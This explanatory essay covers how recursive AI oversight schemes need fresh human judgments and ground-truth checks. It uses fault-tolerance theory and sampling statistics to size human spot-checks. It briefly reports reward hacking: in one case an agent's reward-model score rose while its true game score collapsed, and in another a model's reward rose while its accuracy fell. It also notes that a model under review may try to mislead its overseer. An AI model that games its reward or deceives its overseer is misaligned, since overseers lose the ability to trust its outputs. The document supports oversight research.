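# Keeping recursive AI oversight supplied with fresh human judgments and ground-truth checks

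## Where human judgment enters amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

Recursive oversight is any arrangement in which AI systems help to judge other AI systems, over several levels or several rounds of training. A model learns from a training signal, which is a score, label or correct answer that determines which outputs become more likely. Sometimes a program can supply the signal, as when it counts the points at the end of a game of Go. More often people supply it, by writing example answers or picking the better of two outputs. Recursive oversight is needed because both sources fail on tasks too large for anyone to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where data on the long-term results would take ten years to arrive.

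Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, all proposed in 2018, try to extend human judgment to such tasks by letting models do part of the judging. Because people are slow and expensive, each also trains a model to replace the person for most of the work. The remaining outside input, from people or from tests whose results no model decides, then has to keep the models' judgments accurate.

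One example illustrates all three methods. An engineering firm receives a 400-page report on whether an old dam can hold a higher water level, and wants to know whether the conclusion is sound. No reviewer has a month to spend on it, and none knows hydrology, concrete and statistics equally well. A model could answer in a minute, but it is hard to train one so that its answer deserves to be believed.

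### Amplification

Amplification starts with a person, H, and a model, X. To answer a question without reading the 400 pages, H writes a subquestion ("does the flood estimate in chapter 3 use every recorded flood?"), gives it to a copy of X, and reads the reply. She repeats this a fixed number of times, then composes an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for the person and the copies working together. They then train X to produce the combination's answer on its own, in one go. The improved X makes a better assistant, which improves the combination, and they continue training X to match the combination's new answers.

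At first X answers at random, so the person is in effect working alone. X starts by learning the person's answers to leaf questions, which are subquestions small enough to answer without help, such as whether the figure on page 212 matches the one in the summary. As X learns to answer easier questions, it becomes able to learn the harder ones that depend on them.

Consulting a person, H, for every training example would take too much human labor, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate her decisions. Four processes run in parallel. H and the main model, X, answer some questions together, and the developers record each decision H makes. H′ trains on those records. H′ and X answer many more questions without H, and X trains on those answers.

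The person's knowledge enters through the subquestions she chooses, the way she combines the replies, and the small questions she settles herself. Everything else comes from X or H′. She has to keep contributing because H′ must predict how she would react to X's replies, which change as X learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep updating H′ throughout training.

Ground truth also enters through the "primitive questions" H could ask in their experiments. Each was about a single fact of the problem at hand, and the answers were always correct because X had no part in producing them. In the dam case, this means opening the report at page 212 and reading the number. A firm that has a model do the reading loses this source of ground truth, probably without noticing.

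The experiments involved no people. A hand-written algorithm played H on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. X learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using a real person would have introduced complications. So the result shows that the loop can work when its outside input is free of error, but not whether it can work with the mistakes a tired human reviewer would make.

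### Debate

In debate, the person judges an exchange between models instead of writing subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two models, usually two copies of the same one. Both see the question and commit to an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the models learn by playing against each other.

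Suppose Alice claims that the dam report's conclusion holds. Bob claims that it fails because the flood estimate leaves out 1954. Alice points to an appendix explaining that the gauge was broken that year, and Bob must now attack the appendix or lose. The judge follows this one line of dispute and never sees most of the report. The full justification is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but Irving and colleagues argue that the judge can still learn something about the whole report, because a strong Bob would have chosen a better line of attack if one existed. In their own example, the debaters narrow a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages to a single inference that the judge can check without knowing the field.

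All this rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The authors treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

Outside information enters a debate through the verdict and the passages that the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues insist that a revealed passage "cannot be a lie", because two debaters can argue forever about a coin toss if nobody uncovers the coin. In the dam case, the software that shows the judge the appendix must take it from the report itself, never from Alice's quotation.

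In debate, a model that predicts the human verdict judges most of the debates. Irving and colleagues propose to test it by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. This is a sensible way to check whether the model resembles the human judge, but the two can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Their first experiment again involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Irving and colleagues had already trained the classifier on correctly labeled digits, so its judgments depended on ground truth supplied before the debates began.

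Later work suggests that a model cannot simply replace the human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had laypeople and models weaker than the debaters judge debates on little-known scientific topics. The laypeople's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debates to 57.6% after. The effect on the models varied. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The human result also calls for some caution, because the judges chose between two statements, which puts 57.6% not far above chance, and the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start from a mistaken belief.

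### Recursive reward modeling

A reward model learns to predict a person's feedback. Developers fit it to a user's ratings, then use it to score the many outputs of the system in training (the agent). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this procedure recursive. The first agent, A<sub>1</sub>, learns from feedback that the user can give without help. After that, each agent A<sub>k−1</sub> helps the user evaluate the next agent, A<sub>k</sub>.

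For the dam report, A<sub>1</sub> might learn to check that each table agrees with the text around it, which the user can verify by hand. A<sub>2</sub> learns to review a whole chapter, and the user rates its reviews after A<sub>1</sub> has checked the numbers. A<sub>3</sub> takes on the full report, and A<sub>2</sub> helps the user evaluate A<sub>3</sub>'s work. The scheme depends on the assumption that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so that the assistant's task stays simpler than that of the agent being evaluated.

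The user supplies the ratings at every level. She also decides how to divide up the evaluation, and if nobody asks about the concrete, nothing constrains how A<sub>3</sub> handles it. The reward model replaces her for nearly all of the scoring, and the assistants replace her for most of the reading. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that her share of the work shrinks as k grows. They leave open whether small mistakes by A<sub>k−1</sub> lead to larger ones in A<sub>k</sub> or fade out. Like a computer built from unreliable parts, such a system needs correct input above the lowest level as well as at it.

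In experiments on Atari games, researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. Anyone watching only the reward model would have seen steady progress. The failure was visible in the game score, which was not used in training.

### Independent and shared errors

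In all three schemes, a model takes a person's place, and the easy way to guard against its mistakes is to have several models vote. Voting works against independent errors, which one judge makes and the others usually do not. If one reviewer out of nine misreads a unit, the other eight outvote him. But voting does nothing against shared errors, which all the judges tend to make together. Nine reviewers who learned the same outdated formula will all approve the same wrong number.

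The difference has a simple mathematical form. For K judges who each err with probability ε, and whose errors have an average pairwise correlation ρ, *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the panel's error as

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, the bracket equals K and adding judges does not reduce the variance. In general, K judges are equivalent to K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The high-accuracy frontier models in the same study reached 0.56, and at that level any number of judges is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

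In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that models share errors. They tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. The paper also shows that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given that answer itself. On questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of fifteen models and 90.5% for the best single model. Amplification is very vulnerable to shared errors because its assistants are copies of one model, so a vote among them can remove little besides random mistakes.

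Human errors overlap less with a model's errors than another model's errors do, but the overlap is still substantial. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items related to AI safety. Errors by groups of three raters correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while the errors of two models from different companies correlated at 0.60. The groups were slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%), but they were right on 12.7% of items where Sonnet was wrong, so a checker that is less accurate than the system on average can still be worth paying. Some of the overlap in errors may come from items that are hard for everyone or that have a wrong reference answer, since the datasets only had to have 90% of their labels right.

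### Four conditions for a fresh check

A fresh check is a judgment or test result that can still reveal something about the system. It has to meet four conditions.

1. Its errors are independent of the system's. In practice this is a matter of degree, and the correlation is the thing to measure.
2. Nobody has used it to train or select the system. If the reviewer's verdict on chapter 3 went into the reward model, the reward model's later agreement with that verdict is no evidence. Choosing between two versions of a model by their score on a set of questions uses up those questions too.
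3. It concerns the questions that the system now faces. Verdicts on two-page memos say little about a model that has moved on to 400-page reports, and verdicts on an early model's arguments may miss the tricks of a later one.
4. Someone has measured its own error rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which treats the person as a verifier who may slip, states its guarantees in terms of two numbers that each user has to supply: how often the check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Without such numbers, a disagreement between checker and system could be the fault of either.

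A judge who has read AI output can still be an independent check if, after reading it, she errs in different places from the system. This matters for debate, where the judge's job is to read what two models have written. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people read only AI arguments about the disputed statements, and on balance they moved toward the truth. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no such improvement. Reading AI output can also do harm. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong it was 20.6%, against 36.7% for raters without help, though this was not a randomized comparison.

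Fresh checks can come from three sources. In a human spot-check, a person examines a sampled item, such as one leaf question from the dam report, and reaches her own verdict. An executable test is a program whose result settles a question, such as one that recalculates the flood estimate from the raw gauge data. Held-out verification compares the system's answers with correct answers that the developers kept out of training and selection, or with outcomes that become known later.

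In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen model as judge, and used the answer key only for measurement. When the model had no opponent, its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. Without the answer key, the rising reward would have looked like success. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's accuracy held steady for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was about two points higher. If the team had also used the answer key to decide when to stop training, they would have needed another one to evaluate the result, because the first would have influenced which version of the model they selected.

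## Why errors accumulate without fresh correct input

Computer engineers faced this problem long before reward models existed. A machine with faulty parts makes errors, later steps build on them, and the circuits meant to correct them contain the same faulty parts. Fault-tolerant computing studies how long such a machine can keep working and what it needs from outside. The answers depend mostly on whether the errors are independent and whether the machine receives any correct input after it starts. Both factors also matter for recursive oversight.

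### Noise in a reversible circuit

A reversible circuit can run backwards from its output to its input. Its gates rearrange the possible states of the wires without merging any two. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible, because an output of 0 could come from three different inputs.

In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (1996), Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues added noise to reversible circuits whose inputs are all present at the start. At every time step, each wire flips its value with probability p, independently of the others. They measured the information in the system as the number of wires minus the entropy (the uncertainty, in bits) of their joint state. By this measure, a hundred wires hold 100 bits of information if their values are certain, and none if each value is set by a fair coin toss.

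The loss is easy to follow on a single wire. Suppose it carries a 1 with probability 1/2 + δ/2, so that δ measures how far it is from a coin toss. One round of noise shrinks δ to (1 − 2p)δ. The wire's information is a sum of terms in δ², δ⁴ and higher even powers, so it shrinks at least as fast as δ² does. Aharonov and colleagues proved the same bound for any number of wires:

information after one step ≤ (1 − 2p)² × information before it.

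The gates cannot recover any of the lost information, because a reversible gate leaves the entropy unchanged. With p = 0.01, each step leaves at most 96.04% of the remaining information, so after 100 steps at most 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 1.8%, is left. No error-correcting scheme that obeys these rules can exceed this limit.

The only remedy is to start with more wires. With p = 0.01, a circuit 100 steps deep needs at least 57 wires to preserve one bit of information, and a circuit 1,000 steps deep needs about 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. In general, a useful circuit's size must grow exponentially with its depth. This holds even for a weak definition of "useful", which requires only that, for some input, the chance of the first output bit being 1 differs from 50% by more than one percentage point.

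They also showed that exponential size is enough. For a circuit d steps deep, their construction begins with 3<sup>d</sup> copies of every bit. Each step takes a majority vote within groups of three copies and keeps only the results, which reduces the number of copies by two thirds. The computation has to finish before the copies run out.

Aharonov and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the rules. The full power of ordinary computation returns if constant inputs (such as wires set to 0) can enter at any level instead of only at the start, or if the noise is in the gates instead of the wires.

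A fresh 0 helps because it is free of noise, even though it contributes nothing to the answer. The circuit can move the uncertainty caused by noise onto the new wire and then stop using that wire. A human judgment about chapter 3 of the dam report is a richer input because it also supplies part of the answer.

### How the type of noise changes the need for fresh input

Quantum computers use clean extra qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), called ancillas, for the same purpose. In *Quantum Refrigerator*, Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013) compare error correction to refrigeration because it pumps entropy out of the data and into the ancillas, which have to be cold to absorb it. Ancillas prepared at the start warm up too, so the machine would seem to need a steady stream of fresh ones. Dave Bacon points out in a blog post, *What Are the Assumptions of Classical Fault-Tolerance?*, that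 the 1996 proof deals with classical circuits first, although researchers often present this need as peculiar to quantum computing.

Whether a quantum computer needs a stream of fresh qubits depends on the noise. Ben-Or and colleagues studied how long one with n qubits and no fresh ones could keep computing, assuming perfect gates and independent noise on each qubit.

| Type of noise | Effect on an idle qubit | Running time without fresh qubits |
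|---|---|---|
| Depolarizing | Drives it toward complete randomness | About log n steps |
| Dephasing | Destroys quantum superpositions but leaves a plain 0 or 1 alone | A number of steps polynomial in n |
| Amplitude damping | Pulls it toward one known state | A number of steps exponential in n |

Under dephasing noise, qubits set to 0 at the start stay clean until the machine needs them, and it uses each one once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a machine with a million qubits that uses a thousand at a time can run for about a thousand steps. Amplitude damping is even easier to handle, because an idle qubit drifts toward a known state. The "refrigerator" of the title takes R such qubits, concentrates their remaining disorder in R − 1 of them, and returns one clean qubit. It then sends the others back to storage, where the noise itself cools them again.

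Oversight has loose counterparts to both. A secret answer key does not degrade in storage, but it becomes less useful each time developers use it. A judge with a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, is easier to correct than one that errs in no particular direction, because developers can measure the bias and subtract it. But they need some correct answers from outside to measure it.

### Voting among unreliable parts

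Ordinary computers are not reversible, and they have a much cheaper defense. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, described it in a series of lectures at Caltech. The machine runs three copies of a computation and accepts the value that at least two of them return. If each copy errs independently with probability p, the vote goes wrong only when two or three copies err together, which has probability

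3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time.

Something has to count the votes, and the counter is unreliable too. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, works through the consequences. If the counter errs with probability ε, the error rate after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

The error rate after a vote can never fall below ε. When ε is 1/6 or more, a three-way vote does not reduce the error rate for any p below one half. When ε is 10%, voting helps only if the copies err more than about 15% of the time, and over a long chain of votes the error rate levels off near that figure. Sun also proves that voting among more copies can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to ε.

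Voting once at the end of a long computation is not enough, because by then most copies will have gone wrong somewhere. Gács (1986) explains that information stored anywhere during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained". Von Neumann's design therefore votes after every stage of computing. Gács (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, calls this voting stage a restoring unit and says the design needs order N log N unreliable parts to do the work of N reliable ones. With this modest increase in parts, the machine runs reliably without correct answers from outside, provided that its parts fail independently.

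### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the amplification paper, raised the same problem for AI systems in 2016. If an answer produced by amplification rests on ten decisions and each is bad 1% of the time, the answer is bad about 10% of the time. Suppose developers train a new model to give such answers and then use ten of its decisions to answer a larger question. The model becomes more capable with each round, but the failure rate reaches 63% after this one and practically 100% after the next.

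Whether added steps of reasoning make a conclusion less reliable depends on how the steps combine. In philosophy, Roush's *Justification and the Growth of Error* (2013) starts from the common view that every added step adds a chance of error. But checking a proof or asking an expert also adds steps, and nobody thinks that those make the conclusion worse. Three attempts at one decision can back each other up, but when ten decisions all have to be right, a single mistake is enough to spoil the result.

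Christiano's proposal, reliability amplification, uses the second arrangement to repair the first. Three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy has a probability ε of being bad, the probability that two of the three are bad is of order ε². The failure rate therefore depends mainly on what happens when one copy is bad and two are good. If the good copies always recognize each other's proposals, the failure rate drops from ε to order ε².

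Christiano regarded that as the best case. He expected that good copies would recognize good proposals imperfectly, so voting would cut the failure rate only by some constant factor. If amplification multiplies errors by ten and voting squares them, a small enough starting error shrinks every round, but if voting only divides them by five, the error rate doubles each round.

Christiano also requires that the copies be able to reach a consensus. When machines add numbers, correct copies agree automatically because a sum has one right answer, but a question about what to do may have many acceptable answers. In his example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers cannot settle on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Long tasks make consensus harder because each copy may have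 its own plan. If the group takes copy A's first step and A then fails, the others are left partway through a plan they never understood.

The copies also need roughly balanced abilities, because a bad copy that is much cleverer than the good ones can steer them toward failures too subtle for them to notice. With three copies, the chance that at least one is bad is about 3ε, and adding more copies raises it. Arguing over proposals also takes time away from the original question.

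Finally, Christiano noted that the human and the training procedure limit how reliable the result can become. The human has the same role as von Neumann's vote counter. If she composes the final answer and makes mistakes in 2% of cases, voting among her assistants cannot remove those mistakes.

He assumed that a good copy behaves well on every input, so his scheme does not cover questions that every copy tends to get wrong. He treated the possibility of such questions as a separate problem, security amplification. Voting makes errors on them more likely. For example, if each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

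### A toy model with shared errors

A small model shows how much shared errors matter. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and do not describe any real system. Each answer needs ten subanswers, all of which must be right. Three copies vote on each subanswer. Each copy errs independently with probability e, so the vote fails with probability of about 3e². On a further fraction d of the subanswers, all the copies make the same mistake. The error rate at the next level is then approximately

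e<sub>next</sub> = 10(3e² + d).

If there are no shared errors, voting alone drives the error rate toward zero without human input, as long as the rate starts below 1/30. A starting rate of 1%, for example, falls to 0.3% and then to 0.027%.

With shared errors, the error rate e can settle only at a value that reproduces itself, so it must satisfy 30e² − e + 10d = 0. A real solution exists only when d is at most 1/1200, or about 0.083%. At d = 0.0005, an initial error rate of 1% falls to 0.8%, then 0.69%, and settles near 0.6%.

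At d = 0.001, the error rate never settles at a low level. It goes from 1% to 1.3% and then 1.5%, and for a few rounds it climbs by less than 0.2 points at a time, so an observer might well conclude that it was leveling off. It reaches 4.6% in the tenth round and 17% in the twelfth, and in the thirteenth nearly every answer is wrong.

Suppose people check some subanswers before the next level uses them, and correct a share f of the shared errors. This replaces d with (1 − f)d. At d = 0.001, the scheme becomes stable once f reaches one sixth, but with no margin.

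| Shared error, d | Share of shared errors corrected | Error rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | falls toward zero |
| 0.0005 | none | settles near 0.6% |
| 0.001 | none | runs away |
| 0.001 | one quarter | settles near 1.1% |
| 0.001 | one half | settles near 0.6% |

A reviewer who examines a random sixth of the subanswers and never makes a mistake would correct a sixth of the shared errors. But shared errors occur only once in a thousand subanswers, so if she wrongly overturns one correct answer in every thousand she examines, she adds about as many errors as she removes, and errors grow out of control just as they would without her. Few people are that accurate over a long day of reviewing. A sensible scheme would therefore require a second check before a person could overrule a vote, and some oversight protocols are designed to tolerate a fixed fraction of human errors.

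A shared error has a cause, such as an outdated formula that every copy learned. Once a reviewer has found one instance, the developers can look for the cause and perhaps remove all the others. People therefore don't necessarily have to check a sixth of everything, because that figure applies only if each correction fixes a single answer.

The model also makes the optimistic assumption that the copies' errors are independent at every level, which would require each copy to work from its own separately computed subanswers. With three copies and ten subanswers each, every level multiplies the number of calls by 30, so four levels need 810,000 calls. This exponential growth resembles the 3<sup>d</sup> copies in the reversible circuit. Amplification's training step avoids this growth, but all the later copies then have the same weights. A random mistake in one training example may have no lasting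 effect among thousands of correct ones, but a mistake that survives training will appear in every copy, so training can turn independent errors into shared ones. A model trained repeatedly against one fixed verifier can learn that verifier's mistakes in the same way.

The error rate may also rise within a single run. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more frequent when models answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 did reason first, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed relatively stable. Most deployed systems avoid long runs. Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened, as reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

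That paper also gives an example in which average accuracy poorly predicted the need for human checks. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### How far the analogy reaches

The 1996 theorem does not apply to recursive oversight because it covers reversible circuits, and a vote among AI judges discards information. When a vote reduces three answers to one, nobody can recover the losing answer from the result. Developers can also delete a transcript full of mistakes and start a new copy of the model with an empty one. This is probably the closest thing in oversight to a fresh ancilla. It takes few resources, needs no human judgment, and clears away whatever went wrong during the run, but it does not remove mistakes in the model's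 weights.

The factor (1 − 2p)² appears in a theorem about ordinary circuits by Evans and Schulman, which Sun explains. It limits the information that travels along each path from an input to the output. But an ordinary circuit can copy a value and send it along many paths, so the number of paths can grow faster than the information on each one shrinks. If every gate has k inputs, this requires k(1 − 2p)² to be greater than 1. For three-input gates, the noise level must be below about 21%. Below that level, noise at each step does not by itself make a deep computation fail.

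*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a comparable result for language models. It considers a chain of n calls in which each depends on the one before, and in which the first error ruins everything after it. At every step, the correct answer must be more likely than any single wrong answer by some margin γ. The model then answers each step m times and takes the most common answer, where m is of order

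log(An/δ) / γ².

Here A is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ (unrelated to the δ of the noisy wire) is the acceptable chance that the whole chain fails. Because m grows only with the logarithm of n, a chain ten times as long needs only slightly more samples per step. People contribute nothing after the start. But the condition has to hold at every step, and where the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples only makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

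Copies of a model can remove independent errors by themselves, so the case for fresh input rests on the errors they share. Shared errors are also a gap in fault-tolerance theory. Ben Or and colleagues list, among the necessary assumptions for quantum error correction, that the noise must not make many qubits fail together. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) finds that, in networks of very simple artificial neurons, replicating every unit and voting protects against a single wrong copy but does not increase the tolerance for systematic errors. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one frozen model as "a maximally correlated ensemble". This is a slight overstatement, since random sampling gives the copies some mistakes of their own.

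Li and colleagues give a more direct argument for outside input, one that does not depend on noise. Suppose two situations leave the same record but call for different verdicts. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Their example is a made-up reference in a bibliography, which looks just like a real one until somebody searches for the paper. In the dam report, a clerk may have miscopied the 1954 gauge reading, and someone would have to check the gauge log to find out, because debating the text cannot reveal the error.

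This argument rules out perfect certification from the record. It doesn't show how often a monitor would actually be wrong, and it doesn't apply when the record contains everything needed for the verdict, as when a program checks a formal proof. Li and colleagues also draw on Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's work on computability, but the example of the made-up reference supports the argument well enough without them.

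Experiments with repeated retraining also provide limited evidence. Li and colleagues replot results for OPT-125m, a small language model that researchers trained for several generations on its predecessors' output. Runs that kept 10% of the original text predicted real text better than runs that kept none. But the runs that kept original text also trained for ten passes over the data per generation instead of five, which may explain part of the difference. Other studies that Li and colleagues cite found that test error can stay bounded when the training set accumulates all the real and synthetic data, so in that setting keeping the old correct data can be enough without adding new data.

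Several papers apply von Neumann's ideas to AI. Christiano compared reliability amplification with redundant computation and listed the differences. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a threshold for AI problem-solving in which a verifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones takes the place of component quality. McCourt (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, applies von Neumann's ideas to faulty hardware inside AI models, which is a different problem from faulty judgment.

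*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) draws on research into unreliable computer networks and assumes that a model's errors are not malicious. Under that assumption, 2f + 1 copies can tolerate f faulty ones, whereas malicious faults would require 3f + 1. An overseer cannot assume that 2f + 1 copies are enough, because the model under review may be trying to mislead her.

Nobody appears to have applied the 1996 theorem, or the need for fresh ancillas, to AI oversight, and there is no proof that either carries over. There is also little established theory to use instead. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which aims to provide a quantitative theory, describes most earlier guarantees for multi-level oversight as qualitative.

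*The Ineliminable Anchor* gives a formula for how often outside checks should occur. If each step of a task is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L consecutive steps are all correct with probability at least p<sup>L</sup>. To keep this probability at or above τ, a designer can leave at most ln τ / ln p steps between checks, which is 13 steps when p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5. At that spacing, a 100-step task has eight checks. If each check repairs at least 99% of the faulty work it receives, the chance that any of them leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

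The same model gives a failure rate of just under 1% for a single check at the very end, if the last checker can repair 100 steps of accumulated mistakes as reliably as 13. Under that assumption, the other seven checks would seem pointless. For the dam report, a reviewer would have to find a wrong flood estimate on the last day and correct every chapter that used it.

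## Drawing and sizing a sample of independent human checks

The formulas for spacing checks use numbers that nobody has at the start, such as how often a step is correct and how often all the copies share a mistake. People can estimate these numbers by checking a sample. The sample can be small, because the precision of the estimates depends mostly on how many items people check and very little on how many there are in total. But the sample has to be random, and the checkers have to be more reliable than people often assume.

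Suppose the engineering firm has put dam reports through its system, which split them into 10,000 leaf questions. A model answered each question, and an AI judge checked every answer and passed 90% of them. The firm wants to know how many answers are really correct.

### The procedure

1. Define the population. The firm writes down which items its estimate will cover. Here that means all 10,000 answers, including the ones the judge failed. The result will not cover next year's bridge reports.

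2. Draw at random. Software picks the items with a random number generator, because people left to choose will pick the short ones. The firm can also split the population into groups, called strata, by chapter, subject or the judge's confidence. It then draws at random within each group and weights each group's result by its share of the population. This guarantees enough checks on a small but important group, such as the spillway calculations. Reviewers may not swap a hard item for an easier one. If they cannot settle an item, the firm should record it as unresolved and calculate the result twice, once counting such items as right and once as wrong.

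3. Have people judge blind. Reviewers see the question, the answer and the source pages, but not the AI judge's verdict. They should not learn why an item is in the sample either, since a reviewer who knows that it came from the low-confidence group can guess the verdict. (Reviewers who consult AI tools of their own raise a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

4. Measure agreement between people. Two reviewers judge some of the same items, chosen at random, before they discuss anything.

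5. Correct the AI judge's figures. Only now does the firm compare the human verdicts with the AI ones. If it also wants to choose between several AI judges, it needs other labeled items for that.

### How many checks to make

If a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So if reviewers check 300 random answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n checks with no errors is 3/n.

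| Random checks | 95% upper bound if reviewers find no errors | 95% upper bound if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

To be 95% confident that shared errors stay below the toy model's limit of one subanswer in 1,200, reviewers would have to check about 3,600 randomly chosen subanswers and find no shared errors.

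The table assumes that the checks are independent. If the firm draws 300 answers from one chapter and they all rest on the same flood estimate, it has learned about only that estimate. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for deciding when to correct an AI judge's bias. The rule never wrongly switched the correction on in 6,000 decisions. The rule of thumb would give a bound of 0.05%, but they rightly claim only 6%, probably because the decisions came from 48 sets of items. For 48 independent trials without a failure, the bound is about 6%.

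When errors are common, the firm usually wants a margin of error around an estimate instead of an upper bound. If a share p of n checks find errors, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

### Rare and serious errors

Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a mistake that could lead someone to overfill a reservoir. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, reviewers must check about 30,000 random answers. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours. If reviewers checked only 300 answers and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 wrong answers among the firm's 10,000.

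If reviewers also wrongly reject one sound answer in a thousand, as in the toy model, 30,000 checks will produce about 30 false alarms and three real ones.

Errors this rare are easier to find by checking the answers most likely to contain them. Suppose a warning sign, such as low confidence or a disagreement between two models, picks out 1% of the answers, and this 1% contains 80% of the serious mistakes. Within that group, one answer in 125 is seriously wrong, so about 375 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The remaining mistakes are rarer still, at about one in 50,000 of the other answers, so the same chance of finding one would take roughly 150,000 random checks.

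But nobody knows the 80% figure in advance, and warning signs from models will tend to miss the mistakes the models share. A targeted search therefore helps reviewers find errors but gives a poor estimate of how many there are. If reviewers find ten mistakes among the suspicious answers, the firm should fix them, but it has learned nothing about the other 99% of answers.

A firm can do both at once if every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection. It might check half of the suspicious answers and 1% of the rest. Each error found in the suspicious group then counts as two, and each error found among the rest counts as 100. The estimate is correct on average, but a single error found among the rest changes it a lot. For rare errors with severe consequences, no affordable number of human checks will show that the error is absent, so the firm needs another protection, such as a test that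 runs on every answer.

### Correcting the AI judge's pass rate

For ordinary error rates, a small human sample can be combined with the AI judge's verdicts on everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few trusted measurements. Applied to a pass rate, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, it is

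corrected rate = AI pass rate on all the answers + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the sample.

In the dam example, reviewers check 200 random answers. They fail 12 that the AI judge had passed, and they agree with it on all the answers it had failed. The average difference is −12/200, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 84%.

The uncertainty has two parts. One comes from the AI judge's average over 10,000 answers and the other from the 200 differences:

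1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 10,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

If the firm ignored the AI judge and used only the 200 human verdicts, it would get the same 84%, but with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 5.1 percentage points.

The method helps because people disagree with the judge on only 6% of the answers, while 16% of the answers are wrong, and the same number of checks gives a more precise estimate of a rarer event's rate. Getting within 3.3 points using human verdicts alone would take about 460 of them. Having the AI judge mark another million answers would barely help, since nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human checks.

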